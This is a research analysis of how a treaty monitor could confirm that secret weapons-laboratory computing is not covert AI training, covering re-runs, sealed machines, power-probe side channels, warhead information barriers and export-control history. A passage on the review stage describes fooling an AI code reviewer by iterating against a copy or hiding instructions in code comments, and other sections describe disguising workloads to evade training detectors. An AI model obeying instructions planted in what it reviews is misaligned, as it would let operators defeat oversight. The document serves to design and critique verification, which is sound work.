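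### Do simulations repeat exactly?

Re-running avoids the overhead of such proofs, but it works best if the same program always gives the same result. Cankaya argues that AI inference can meet this standard. The operator has to avoid calculations whose order depends on chance timing, and record the chip type, the software versions, how the work was divided among the chips and how many requests the model handled together. Cankaya has reproduced results exactly with a 4-billion-parameter model, even without identical hardware.

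In simulations, the order of additions matters for the same reason. FP64 has no room for the last digit of 10^16 + 1, so

(10^16 + 1) − 10^16 = 0

while

(10^16 − 10^16) + 1 = 1

When thousands of chips contribute to a sum, the order of addition may depend on which chips finish first. Two runs of a Monte Carlo simulation may therefore produce totals that differ in the last digit, even if each particle follows exactly the same path in both. Programmers can fix the order, but this may slow the program, and a laboratory would be reluctant to alter codes it has spent years testing.

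Small differences can also grow. If a difference in the sixteenth digit doubled every 100 intervals, it would reach the first digit after about 5,000 intervals. The Ares problem mentioned earlier had 25,000. The monitor could avoid this by re-running short stretches between saved states. Accepting approximate matches would be easier for everyone, but it would again let the operator hide a model in the final digits.

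### Who could run a secret code

Cankaya proposes a guarded room inside the operator's facility with three small groups of computers: one that the operator trusts, one that the monitor trusts and one that a third party trusts. Each group repeats the work separately, and an answer leaves the room only if all three results match. A weapons laboratory would have to load its code onto computers built by a rival state. Cankaya concedes that leaking even a few bits could matter, and that a malicious computer could leak one bit by returning a different result. The room might also be too small. A simulation can fill the memory of 10,000 chips, up to 800 terabytes, while Cankaya imagines a room with perhaps three racks.

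Inspectors with security clearances could read the code instead. But the monitor would have little reason to trust inspectors who were citizens of the host state, and foreign inspectors would learn about weapon designs. If the foreign inspectors came from a state without nuclear weapons, showing them the code could also violate the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which forbids nuclear states from helping others build nuclear weapons.

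The laboratory could also repeat the work on its own machine while the monitor keeps the machine sealed off. This adapts Cankaya's idea of having a small trusted device send work to fast, untrusted chips without revealing the expected result. The monitor first fills the machine's memory with random data and requests random pieces back, to make sure that the machine has no stored copy of the result. If the machine returns every requested piece, its memory has no room for anything else. Cankaya expects the filling and checking to take tens of minutes for the memory of a group of chips and hours for its disks, though experiments with the method are at an early stage.

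Eight re-runs a year would be enough to enforce a limit of 10^26 operations. At six hours each, they would occupy the whole machine for two days. A limit of 10^24 operations needs about 1,000 re-runs, which would take more than two thirds of the year at six hours each. At ten minutes each they would take a week, not counting the time to wipe the memory.

### One secret job from start to finish

For a weapons laboratory, the most promising combination is probably a gateway record, a re-run on the sealed machine and some check of what the code does. An AI reviewer might do that check. In Cankaya's Agentic Witnessing protocol, a language model reads private files and answers a question about them with only "true", "false", "unsure" or "error".

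Suppose a physicist wants to run a secret simulation for six hours on 2,000 chips:

| Stage | What happens | What the monitor must trust | What the laboratory must trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review | On the sealed machine, the AI reviewer checks whether the source code could train a model. The machine then compiles the code and hashes the program. | Nobody can fool the reviewer | Only the answer and the hash leave |
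| Start | The program and its input pass through the gateway | The machine has no other connection | Nobody can reverse the hashes |
| Run | The chips work for six hours and send out a hash of their memory every ten minutes | Nothing else runs on the chips | The hashes and their timing reveal little |
| Finish | The results pass through the gateway | No signals leave by radio or power line | The gateway sends the monitor only hashes |
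| Selection | The monitor picks one ten-minute stretch | The laboratory can't predict the choice | The choices are random and don't target particular work |
| Re-run | The wiped machine repeats the stretch | The wipe left no room for a stored result | The monitor's equipment keeps no data |
| Answer | A device compares the hashes and shows "match" or "no match" | The device is honest | The device shows nothing else |

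The laboratory could recreate any state of the computer's memory by rerunning the code from an earlier state, as long as the code gives exactly the same results each time, so it would not have to save the memory every ten minutes. The comparison device resembles the information barriers used in nuclear arms control. It only compares two short numbers, so it could be simple enough for both sides to inspect.

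The review is probably the weakest stage. The laboratory could test its code on a copy of the reviewer until the code passed, or hide instructions to the reviewer in the code's comments. If the reviewer passed code for a forbidden training run, all the later stages would still confirm that the code had run as declared.

The comparison could also cause false alarms. If one bit differs, the hashes don't match, and the monitor can't tell a hardware fault from cheating. Cankaya wants the two sides to agree in advance on how to investigate such cases. They might also allow a small number of unexplained mismatches each year, but a laboratory could then cheat occasionally without exceeding the limit.

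During the original run, the laboratory could still train a model on the same chips while the simulation waited for memory. Timing the re-run would help to reveal this. If the machine repeats a ten-minute stretch in six minutes, four minutes of the original run are unexplained. An operator could hide the difference by declaring an inefficient program, so the monitor should also attach a power probe during the re-run. The probe would make a reference recording of the secret code's power use while the sealed machine ran only the program that the reviewer had approved.

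## What monitoring could reveal, and experience with shielding nuclear secrets

A power probe would help a monitor check a secret job, but the recording could also interest the monitor's intelligence service. Nobody has published an attempt to learn about a weapon from a simulation's power use. The closest evidence comes from security researchers who have tried to copy neural networks by measuring the chips that run them.

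### What chip signals have given away

Maia, Xiao and colleagues (2021), in *Can one hear the shape of a neural network?*, held a $3 magnetic sensor within a few millimetres of a GPU's power cable and took 47,000 readings a second to try to recover a network's architecture, meaning the type, order and size of its layers. A GPU finishes each operation before it starts the next, and the signal drops sharply in between, so a classifier can label each operation's segment of the recording. They recovered the exact sequence of operations for 40 of 64 test networks. They also rebuilt seven well-known networks from their signals and trained the copies, which performed about as well as the originals.

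The signal depended on the kind of operation and the amount of data, not on the numbers in the calculation. If simulations behave similarly, such a sensor might reveal the order in which a weapons code runs its physics routines and roughly how large the problem is, but not the dimensions of the weapon. A foreign government would also have trouble interpreting the recording. Maia and colleagues trained their classifiers on labelled recordings of 500 networks, but outsiders have no such recordings of secret codes. Another nuclear state could record its own weapons codes instead, though these might differ too much to help.

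Faster sensors can recover the numbers too. In *Kraken*, Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues (2026) took 20 billion readings a second with a probe directly above a small Nvidia chip and extracted parameters from a two-layer image-recognition network. The method requires the attacker to know the network's input data, and an outsider watching a weapons simulation would not know the simulation's inputs.

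Distance gives only limited protection. Horvath and colleagues also detected leakage from a larger GPU one metre away, through glass, although they call this part of the work exploratory. Xiao, Feng and colleagues recovered network architectures from the radio emissions of consumer GPUs up to six metres away, and through walls. Their system, ModelSpy, estimated the layers' settings with 94% accuracy. In a room with thousands of chips, overlapping signals should make such attacks harder, unless the chips all do the same thing at the same moment, as they often do in a large simulation.

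A signal can give away data without containing any of the data's values. Some language models divide their parameters into groups called experts and use only a few of them for each token. Nuriyev and Kulp (2026), in *Expert Selections in MoE Models Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, tested how much text they could recover from a list of the experts used. Each of their model's 24 layers chose 4 of 32 experts. That allows 35,960 combinations per layer, or about 15 bits of information, and at most

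24 × log₂(35,960) ≈ 363 bits

for each token. The model chooses some combinations more often than others, which reduces the maximum to 206 bits by Nuriyev and Kulp's estimate, and correlations between the layers' choices reduce it further. But identifying one token in a vocabulary of about 201,000 takes only 18 bits. Their decoder recovered 91.2% of the tokens in passages of 32 tokens, and adding random errors to the list reduced the leak without ending it. They took the list from the model itself, so an attacker with a sensor would still have to work out which experts were active.

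The steps a physics code runs also depend on its data. Many codes use a finer grid where conditions change quickly, or start a new calculation when a material reaches a certain temperature. An expert might therefore learn something about the simulated object from when each routine starts, though nobody has tested this.

### Which facts about a simulation are secret

In the United States, data on the design, manufacture or use of nuclear weapons is *Restricted Data* unless the government has declassified it. The Department of Energy's *RD/FRD Indicators* (2026), a booklet for document reviewers, lists dimensions, materials and yields among the sensitive subjects. The input files of a weapons simulation contain much of this information. A chart from 2000, *Nuclear Weapons Restricted Data Downloaded by Dr. Lee onto Portable Tapes*, describes such files as electronic blueprints with the weapons'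 exact dimensions and geometry.

Older published guidance also covers weapon design codes. Their names are public, but all other descriptions of them are classified, as is the fact that weapon designers use a particular unclassified code. This last rule matters for monitoring because researchers have already identified programs from a rack's power draw. If a sensor's data showed that a weapons machine was running an open-source fluid code, it could expose a classified fact, even though anyone can download the code.

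The public rules don't specifically mention problem size, run time or frequency of use. The right-hand column of this table is an estimate of what each fact might reveal.

| Fact | Status | What a foreign expert might infer |
|---|---|---|
| Number of chips and peak power | Public for El Capitan | Little beyond the machine's capacity |
| Name of a weapons code | Public | Little |
| Use of an ordinary code for weapon design | Classified | Which methods the designers rely on |
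| Contents of an input file | Classified | The design itself |
| Problem size | No specific public rule | How much detail the designers need |
| Run time | No specific public rule | How efficient the code is |
| Frequency of use | No specific public rule | Whether a weapon has a fault or a new design is under way |

In a 1997 review, the Fundamental Classification Policy Review Group wrote that American classification officers tend to classify when in doubt, but not to classify what they cannot protect, such as features that anyone can see. They may therefore leave a building's total electricity use unclassified, since the power company already knows it. The laboratory can protect readings from a probe inside the computer room, so officers would probably classify them. They might make exceptions, since Livermore has published the average power of some production codes running unclassified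 problems.

The rules also restrict who may see the readings. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Control of Nuclear Weapon Data* (2026) abolished a special category that had covered weapon design codes, but anyone who wants access to nuclear weapon data still needs a clearance and a need to know. Foreign nationals may have access only where a cooperation agreement and the Atomic Energy Act permit it, so an inspector from a rival state could not lawfully receive classified readings without that permission.

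Emission-security rules are another obstacle. TEMPEST is the American codename for work on signals that escape from equipment handling secrets. According to *TEMPEST: A Signal Problem*, a declassified National Security Agency history, engineers at Bell Labs noticed during the Second World War that an encryption machine caused spikes on an oscilloscope across the room. They later recorded its signals from about 80 feet away and recovered roughly 75% of the text.

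The exact American emission limits are secret, but the principles are public. NATO defines three levels of protection, based on whether an eavesdropper might get within about 1, 20 or 100 metres. Installation rules separate "red" wiring, which carries unencrypted secrets, from "black" wiring, which may leave the secure area. A foreign-owned probe with a data cable to the outside would connect the two. The laboratory's emission-security staff would probably reject it unless filters and a very limited output blocked everything except the agreed answer.

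### How slow the sensor could be

The laboratory would lose less information to a slower sensor. This table compares what researchers have achieved at different speeds, with the amount of data based on 16 bits per reading:

| Readings per second | Data per day | Value to the monitor | Demonstrated leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 billion | 3.5 petabytes | Far faster than necessary | Parameters of a small network |
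| 10 million | 1.7 terabytes | 97% accuracy in recognising training, inference and non-AI work | At least the leaks of slower sensors |
| 38,000 to 47,000 | 7 to 8 gigabytes | 95% accuracy at 38,000 | Network architecture at 47,000 |
| 120 | 21 megabytes | Untested | Identity of some programs |
| 2 | 350 kilobytes | At least 96% detection of undisguised training, in simulated facilities | Untested |
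| 0.1 | 17 kilobytes | Too slow for most training rhythms | Groups of similar jobs |

The slowest probe that Gargiulo and Kulp tested was almost as fast as the sensor that revealed network architectures. A much slower probe might still detect training, because they found that the phases of a training step differ most clearly below 200 hertz. Capturing those signals takes just over 400 readings a second. Maia and colleagues expect even a rate somewhat below 47,000 readings a second to miss short operations, so 400 should hide much of a program's internal structure. But Copos and Peisert identified programs at less than a third of that rate, so slowing the sensor could protect a code's details without hiding which code is running.

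Taking fewer readings also doesn't exclude fast signals by itself, because any signal faster than half the sampling rate appears in the recording as a slower one, an effect called *aliasing*. Kimpson's equipment had no filter to prevent this. During training, the fast signals added at most 0.32% to the variance he recorded, but on an idle chip they could have contributed up to 13 times as much as the genuine slow signals. A laboratory should therefore insist on a physical filter between the probe and the recorder. The filter needs only a few resistors and capacitors, which both sides can inspect much more easily than software that is supposed to discard readings.

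### Delays, local processing and one-word answers

Releasing readings late would make it less useful to learn when a team was busy, but weapon designs stay sensitive too long for a delay to protect them. Most American secrets become public automatically after a set date or event, but a reviewer must always examine Restricted Data, which includes weapon designs, before releasing it. Delay would also weaken enforcement. If readings from 10,000 H100s arrived 30 days late, the monitor could still stop a 117-day run of 10^26 operations, but it would learn of a 28-hour run of 10^24 operations about four weeks after the run ended.

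Another remedy is to analyse the readings inside the laboratory and then delete them. Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier reduces about 50 million readings to 30 numbers. Those numbers are still enough to classify programs, so they would have to stay in the laboratory, and only the classifier's result would leave.

A yes-or-no answer contains at most one bit. One answer a day for the whole machine would reveal at most 365 bits a year, about as much as 46 characters of ordinary computer text. If alarms are independent and each day has a probability p of an alarm, the average information per answer is

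H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

With p = 1%, this comes to 0.08 bits a day, or about 30 bits a year. The number of answers matters as much as their length. With one answer every 30 seconds for each of 10,000 chips, the total could exceed a gigabyte a year. Changes in the pattern of alarms might also show when the laboratory switched codes.

Even a few bits could be harmful if the monitor chose what they meant. For example, the monitor could secretly program the device to raise a "false alarm" whenever a particular simulation ran. The laboratory therefore has to know how the device reaches its answer, and the monitor has to know that the laboratory hasn't altered the device.

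### Attribute and template checks on warheads

Arms-control researchers have worked on the same problem for decades. A state may want to show that an object it is about to dismantle is a real nuclear warhead, but a detailed measurement would expose the design. In 1989, American scientists placed a gamma-ray detector near a cruise missile on the Soviet ship *Slava*, and the readings showed that its warhead contained plutonium and uranium-235. More thorough measurements could reveal the amounts and shapes of these materials.

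An *attribute check* tests only for agreed properties. From 1996 to 2002, the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency worked on such checks in the Trilateral Initiative. Their equipment was meant to confirm that a closed container held plutonium, that the mass was above an agreed minimum, and that the ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239 was below 0.1, as it is in weapons-grade material. Inspectors would learn that the mass exceeded the minimum, but not the exact mass. The weakness is that a plain lump of plutonium could pass.

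A *template check* compares the object with a reference warhead. Sandia built a system that does this using gamma-ray measurements. A fake is less likely to pass, but the stored template is secret, and the comparison proves nothing if the reference warhead was a fake. Inspectors could reduce this risk by choosing the reference at random from the warheads on deployed missiles, since a state that put fakes there would weaken its deterrent.

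### Information barriers and the two kinds of trust

Both checks usually rely on an information barrier, a closed box with a detector and a computer inside and little more than a red and a green light outside. The host needs *certification*, which is confidence that the box leaks nothing through radio signals, hidden memory or the timing of its lights. The inspector needs *authentication*, which is confidence that the green light depends on the measurement and not on a hidden switch. The two needs conflict after the measurement, when the inspector would like to take the box apart but the host fears it still contains secrets.

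Random selection helps inspectors guard against tampered equipment. For example, the host could supply ten identical boxes, and the inspector could pick one to use and take the other nine home to dismantle. If the host has rigged one box, the inspector has a one-in-ten chance of using it. If the host has rigged two, the inspector takes at least one of them home. This works only if a careful examination would reveal the tampering, so researchers prefer simple parts. Moritz Kütt and Alexander Glaser built a prototype around the 6502, a 1970s processor with only a few thousand transistors. Nobody could have planned to sabotage a future warhead inspection when those chips were made.

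Britain and Norway rehearsed the whole process in a project that began in 2007. In a 2009 exercise they swapped roles: Norway played a nuclear state dismantling a weapon, and Britain played the inspectors from a non-nuclear state. They used radioactive cobalt in place of plutonium, so no real design was at risk. They designed the information barrier together because neither side could fully trust one the other had built alone. Their success is encouraging, but they are allies, and rival states would find the same cooperation harder.

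### Comparing warheads without recording the secret

Glaser, Barak and Goldston (2014), in *A Zero-Knowledge Protocol for Nuclear Warhead Verification*, proposed a template check that never records the secret measurement in readable form. It uses detectors that count neutrons passing through an object:

1. The host secretly gives each detector a starting count. If the genuine warhead would add T neutrons at that position, the host starts the detector at N − T, with the same N for all positions.
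2. The inspector decides at random which set of detectors goes with the reference warhead and which with the object under test.
3. A neutron beam passes through each object and adds to the counts.
4. The inspector reads the totals, which should all be close to N.

Suppose N is 1,000 and a genuine warhead would add 300 neutrons at one position and 550 at another. The host sets those detectors to 700 and 450, and both end near 1,000. A fake that lets 400 neutrons through at the first position produces a total of 1,100. Random variation is about √1,000 ≈ 32, so an excess of 100 is suspicious. The host also varies the starting counts randomly by the right amount, so the noise in the totals doesn't reveal T.

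If the host sets one group of detectors to suit a fake, the inspector has an even chance of pairing that group with the genuine reference, which would produce the wrong totals. The chance of exposing the fraud after n rounds is 1 − (1/2)^n, or 97% after five.

The counts can be recorded as visible bubbles in a gel, which removes the need for trusted electronics. The 2014 paper tested the idea only in computer simulations. In 2016, Philippe, Goldston, Glaser and d'Errico used such detectors to distinguish arrangements of aluminium and steel cubes. In 2018, Vavrek, Henderson and Danagoulian at MIT demonstrated a related method that uses gamma rays and a foil whose composition only the host knows. They could tell when lead had replaced uranium in a mock warhead. No published experiment with either method has used a real warhead.

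### From warheads to workloads

On a supercomputer, "does not resemble training" would be an attribute and "matches the recorded code" would be a template.

| Check | Secret that the device must store | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Does not resemble training | None, if the examples are public | Some simulations may look like training |
| Matches the recorded code | A recording of each secret code | The recording may be incomplete or contain training |

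The attribute check looks easier to shield. Both sides could build the classifier from public programs and study identical copies at home. The installed device would need to hold secret readings only for the few seconds it takes to analyse them. The check would lose much of this advantage if the classifier had to learn from classified simulations to avoid false alarms.

Arms-control inspectors have also used radiation to rule out forbidden objects. Under the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, they measured neutrons outside Soviet missile canisters to confirm that the canisters held permitted SS-25s, not banned SS-20s. The neutron pattern depended on the missile's warheads and a state could not easily alter it, whereas an operator can alter a program's power use with a software change that slows the program somewhat. A training detector therefore has to work despite deliberate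 disguise much more often than a neutron detector does.

Templates transfer less well because a warhead is a fixed object, while the work on a computer can change every hour. The American stockpile has fewer than ten basic types of warhead, but the earlier example of a laboratory with 20 codes required 800 recordings. Inspectors also have no good equivalent of choosing a warhead from a deployed missile. They could record a random job from the laboratory's queue, but a state would lose little by putting a fake job there.

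A zero-knowledge comparison of power readings would also leak information if the code's timing varied between runs. Suppose a code draws 700 watts and then 400, and the host adds a secret signal of 300 watts and then 600, so that the inspector sees a steady 1,000. If the code reaches the second phase a tenth of a second late, the inspector briefly sees 700 + 600 = 1,300 watts. That reveals when the first phase ended and that the code's power then fell by 300 watts. The warhead method also leaks information when an object doesn't match its reference, but an honest host can expect genuine warheads of one type to match, whereas its simulations may drift out of step every time they run.

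The device would also have to work for much longer than one used to check warheads. If a state dismantled 1,000 warheads over ten years, inspectors would need 1,000 answers, and both sides could attend each measurement. A device that gave hourly answers about one supercomputer would produce 87,600 over the same period, mostly with no inspector present. Both sides would have to seal the device and watch it for years, and the laboratory would probably never let the inspector take it away for examination.

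States could rehearse such an arrangement before using it on classified work. As in the British–Norwegian exercise, the host could use an unclassified substitute, running a physics code in place of a weapons code. On some days, it could secretly train a model. The inspectors would see only the device's results. A separate team would have access to the raw readings and try to work out what the host had simulated.

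## The historical record: exported supercomputers and military nuclear fuel

No nuclear-armed state has let a rival check what its weapons computers run. The United States did try to control what other countries ran on American supercomputers, but in that case weapons work was the forbidden use rather than the permitted one. A buyer could forecast the weather or search for oil but could not simulate nuclear weapons.

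### Conditions on exported supercomputers

Cray Research, an American company, began selling supercomputers in the mid-1970s. After Japanese companies learned to make them too, the American and Japanese governments agreed in 1984 to coordinate their export controls. Johnston (1998), in *U.S. Export Control Policy in the High Performance Computer Sector*, judges that the controls worked until the mid- to late 1980s. The machines were large, few existed, and buyers needed the maker's help for years, so it was hard to acquire or use one secretly.

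A *security safeguard plan* set out the conditions for a sale. According to Arquilla's *Between a Rock and a Hard-Drive* (1996), the maker's technicians typically ran the computer in a separate, secured facility, and the buyer received only the results. The export rules contained up to 36 possible conditions. *High Performance Computers* (1999), a chapter in the report of a House select committee that investigated transfers of American technology to China, lists several, including a daily inspection of the computer's usage logs and a quarterly audit by an independent consultant.

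Remote users needed separate rules because a guard in the computer room could not see them. BIS's *General Policy and Processing Guidance for High Performance Computer Licenses*, issued by the Commerce Department's export-control bureau in the early 2000s, told exporters to state where remote users were and how much access they would have. If these users could run any program, each site might need its own addition to the plan, usually signed by someone responsible for that site. A large company whose remote users could run only certain software, such as financial programs, needed just one plan.

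If the buyer was a military body or a university, or the computer was very powerful, an agency of the buyer's government usually had to certify the plan as well. For a university, this made the government answerable for the promise too. It would add little for a weapons laboratory, which already belongs to the state.

The conditions also depended on the monitor being able to inspect the permitted programs. An American technician could run a weather service's code, and an auditor could read its logs, because the service had little to hide. A weapons computer's permitted programs are secret, so a monitor could not inspect them in the same way.

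Weather models and weapons codes both simulate fluids, usually in FP64, so a monitor with only a power meter or a traffic sensor would have struggled to tell them apart. AI training probably differs more from both than they do from each other, so it should be easier to distinguish by such readings. The export controls relied on access rules and records instead, so their history doesn't show how well the sensors described earlier would work.

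### The Cray sales to India

India bought a Cray for its weather service, which used it to track monsoons. In May 1992, Indian newspapers complained that the country's aeronautical engineers had no access to it. The *Times of India* reported that scientists had asked to do "urgent calculations" for a combat aircraft and surface-to-surface missiles and had been refused. Cray officials cited these articles as proof that the safeguards worked, according to *Cray Deal a Casualty of Atomic Weapon Fears* (Auerbach, 1993).

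This is rare public evidence about compliance on a monitored supercomputer, but it is weak. Cray had wanted approval for a second sale to India, so it had an incentive to present the first one as a success. The story suggests that the limits on access held, but because the scientists had asked openly, it doesn't show that anyone would have noticed a missile calculation submitted as weather research.

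The second computer, priced at $10 million, was for the Indian Institute of Science in Bangalore. Officials in Washington argued for two years about how to keep it from being used for nuclear weapons and missiles. India withdrew in December 1992. Cray could not find another buyer, so it used the finished machine to test replacement parts.

By then India had its own supercomputer, the Param, which linked up to 256 small, readily available computers. Auerbach reports that the latest model was 28 times as powerful as the Cray that India had ordered. A Param cost $350,000, and India could use it in its nuclear programme without conditions. Two Russian research institutes had bought one.

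A Cray executive complained that the American government had created a competitor. Gary Milhollin, who campaigned against the spread of nuclear weapons, thought the outcome vindicated the policy, since India had been forced to build its own machine, the Param. Both were partly right. *Export Controls* (1998), a report by the General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, found that India's computers still lagged well behind American ones in quality and power. But India refused American officials access to the Param, so they could not test it.

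A state that found monitoring too intrusive might likewise build a machine outside the agreement. The lower the compute threshold, the smaller that machine could be and the easier it would be to hide.

### Rising thresholds and cheap parallel machines

The United States measured the performance of exported computers in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). The levels in this table come from Johnston, the select committee and BIS. The levels served different purposes, but they show how quickly the government narrowed its attention to more powerful machines.

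| Period | Level in MTOPS | What applied above it |
|---|---|---|
| Early 1990s | 195 | Security safeguards |
| From 1996 | 10,000 | Possible safeguards for countries such as China and Russia |
| Early 2000s | 190,000 | Reports on licensed shipments to such countries |

Computer companies lobbied for these changes. They had a practical argument, because by 1993, according to Johnston, ordinary workstations were powerful enough to exceed the 195 limit. The formal safeguard requirements also became less strict. Arquilla notes that the policy announced in 1995 did not make safeguards mandatory even for the most advanced machines.

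Parallel computing then made the limits easier to avoid. In April 1998, Los Alamos built a computer called Avalon in four days from 70 ordinary processors, for $150,000. It reached 37,905 MTOPS, nearly four times the level at which the government might demand safeguards on an export to China. A few months earlier, experts from industry and government had concluded that such clusters could not replace supercomputers for every military problem. Some programs needed years of rewriting to run on clusters, and others would never run well on them.

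The government also did not know how much computing most of the forbidden work required. GAO found that officials had studied this only for nuclear weapons. Personal computers were adequate for the simple weapon designs that a new nuclear state could produce. Limits on computing suit large AI training better because developers can't train the largest models on a few desktop computers. But the thresholds in an AI agreement would probably have to fall over time instead of rising, so the monitor would have more machines to watch each year.

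### What officials checked

In 1991, the American and Russian academies of science proposed that American officials read detailed usage logs from computers exported to Russia. According to the select committee, Commerce Department officials told GAO in 1998 that they might have reviewed such logs in the past but no longer did, that they had made no short-notice visits, and that they were not monitoring any computer remotely. They regarded compliance as the exporter's responsibility.

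When American officials did visit a computer, they had no special training and could do little more than confirm that it was there. Experts from the weapons laboratories told GAO that it was easy to conceal how a computer was being used. An inspector could find out by examining the data inside the machine, but this was expensive and intrusive and required a skilled analyst.

China had refused such visits since the early 1980s, citing its sovereignty. It agreed to them in June 1998 with conditions that the select committee thought made the agreement useless:

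- American requests were not binding.
- A Chinese ministry would carry out any check, and American embassy staff could attend only if invited.
- No check could take place more than six months after the computer arrived.

By mid-November the two sides had completed one check, though China may have received 603 American high-performance computers since 1996. Many of these imported machines were declared as civilian, and a state would surely be more protective of a computer that held its own weapon designs.

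The American weapons laboratories had trouble monitoring their own computers too. The select committee found that the laboratories had no effective system for auditing the programs that Chinese visitors ran, so they could not rule out that the visitors had done weapons work. The laboratories owned the computers and could read every file on them, which put them in a far better position than a treaty monitor would be in.

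### Machines that escaped and misuse that went unnoticed

The best-known violations involved computers that were never effectively monitored. In July 1998, the Justice Department announced that an IBM subsidiary had pleaded guilty to 17 counts of breaking export law by selling computers to Arzamas-16, a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory. The subsidiary paid an $8.5 million fine. Investigators were also examining a Silicon Graphics sale to Chelyabinsk-70, another Russian weapons laboratory.

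In a Chinese case, a Hong Kong dealer sold a Sun Microsystems computer to a scientific institute, but the computer went to a different institute in Changsha. A Chinese ministry later told American officials that the buyer had military ties, that the computer's stated use was fictitious and that the Changsha institute did not exist. The computer returned to the United States in November 1997.

These cases are all failures to find or control the machine, which chip tracking and satellite images can help with. No monitor in them examined a computer's work and mistook a weapons simulation for something harmless. Workload checks are meant to prevent that mistake, and the export controls provide almost no evidence about how well such checks perform. Officials had stopped reading the logs, so they could have missed any amount of misuse on safeguarded computers. Nobody can calculate a rate of missed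 violations or false alarms from this record.

### Tags and technical safeguards

The select committee also looked at ways to improve the checks. One, from a 1996 RAND study, was to attach an electronic tag that would report the computer's position by satellite. A more advanced tag might report what the equipment was doing. In RAND's example, a machine tool could report whether it had made parts resembling aircraft components. The study warned that buyers would choose untagged products unless every seller used the tags, and that tags should never be the only form of oversight.

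Engineers were already developing four technical safeguards in 1994. Each resembles a current proposal for AI chips and would run into a problem at a weapons laboratory.

| Safeguard from the 1990s | Similar proposal today | Difficulty at a weapons laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Operating system that runs only approved programs | Attestation | Someone has to approve secret programs |
| Recorder inside the computer whose entries nobody can change | Signed telemetry | The recording may itself be secret |
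| Software that stops the computer unless the maker updates it | Chips that switch off if verification fails | A foreign body could halt weapons work |
| Software that searches activity logs for suspicious entries | Workload classifiers | The logs may show which codes run and when |

The designers expected the restricted operating system to be most useful to organisations such as weather centres, oil companies, car makers and banks, which could show their programs to the people approving them. The select committee thought the log-searching software was very promising, but no safeguard had yet proved at once cheap, sensitive enough to detect most illegal activity, and hard for a determined opponent to defeat.

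### Nuclear fuel for submarines

Nuclear inspectors have a rule for military work that is permitted but must stay secret. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and agree to let the IAEA inspect their nuclear material. They may still use that material to power a submarine. Paragraph 14 of INFCIRC/153, the model for these states' agreements with the IAEA, sets out how they can withdraw material from normal safeguards for this purpose.

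The state must tell the IAEA about the planned activity. It must also confirm that it will not use the material in nuclear weapons while safeguards are suspended, and that the activity breaks no earlier promise to use the material only for peaceful purposes. The two sides then agree, as far as possible, on the period or circumstances in which safeguards will not apply. The state must keep the IAEA informed of the total quantity and composition of the withdrawn material. Safeguards resume when the material returns to peaceful use.

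The IAEA has to agree to the timing, procedures and reports, but it does not approve the military activity or receive classified knowledge of it. An inspector could therefore know how much uranium a navy had withdrawn without learning how the submarine's reactor worked.

The rule dates from the early 1970s, but no state has yet put it into practice. Australia may be the first, because it plans to replace six diesel submarines with eight nuclear-powered ones under AUKUS, its partnership with Britain and the United States. Its talks with the IAEA were still under way in June 2026, according to *Agenda item 11* (Australian Permanent Mission to the United Nations, Vienna, 2026). They covered the inspection of new facilities and the structure of the *material balance area*, the zone for which inspectors compare the nuclear material going in and out with what remains. The IAEA had already visited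 relevant sites and taken environmental samples, which can contain traces of undeclared nuclear work.

Australia and the IAEA had still not agreed on an arrangement in September 2026. In a speech that month, *UK Right of Reply on behalf of AUKUS partners IAEA September 2026* (FCDO, 2026), a British diplomat promised that the arrangement will go to the IAEA's Board of Governors once they agree on it. China has repeatedly put the project on the Board's agenda, and the AUKUS partners accuse China of political interference.

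Brazil is negotiating "special procedures" under a separate agreement that also involves Argentina and the two countries' joint inspection agency (Australian Permanent Mission to the United Nations, Vienna, *Agenda item 5(e): Naval Nuclear Propulsion*). The procedures will not be applied to a submarine at sea for a long time, because Brazil's first nuclear-powered submarine is now due in 2038, 13 years late (Petrov, 2026, *Brazil Nuclear Submarine Delayed to 2038 as Funding Falls Short*).

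InDepthNews warns that the terms Australia and Brazil obtain will set precedents for every later country that wants nuclear-powered submarines. South Korea is already one of those countries, and The Korea Herald's *IAEA says S. Korea notifies intent to consult on safeguards arrangement* (2026) reports that it formally asked to begin talks in September.

### A similar exemption for chips

An AI agreement could copy the fuel rule. A state would declare how many chips it was setting aside for secret work, where they were and when they would return to normal monitoring. It would promise not to use them for a large training run and would reveal nothing about its programs. A weapons laboratory would find this much easier to accept than a probe or a re-run.

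The weakness of the fuel rule is that it does not check the military use. Inspectors account for the material before and after, which works because they can still measure the uranium afterward. This method would not work for computing, because a chip that comes back after a year looks the same whether it ran simulations or trained a model.

The monitor could compensate by limiting the number of exempt chips. Under a limit of 10^26 operations, the exempt group would have to stay below about 3,200 H100s, the number that could reach the limit in a year. Under a limit of 10^24, even 32 chips would be too many. A smaller group would still reach the limit eventually, because the laboratory could save the model's parameters and continue training the next year. The exemption would have to expire before the group reached the limit, or the laboratory would have to accept some check on the saved parameters.

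The fuel rule also applies only to states without nuclear weapons. The Non-Proliferation Treaty does not require the five nuclear-armed states it recognises to put their military nuclear work under safeguards, and those states have the weapons laboratories that an AI agreement would most need to cover.

The bargaining position would also be different. The United States could refuse to sell a Cray to any buyer who rejected its conditions. A nuclear-armed state that already owns its machine does not need a seller's approval, so it would let rivals monitor the machine only in exchange for something it valued, most plausibly the right to monitor theirs.
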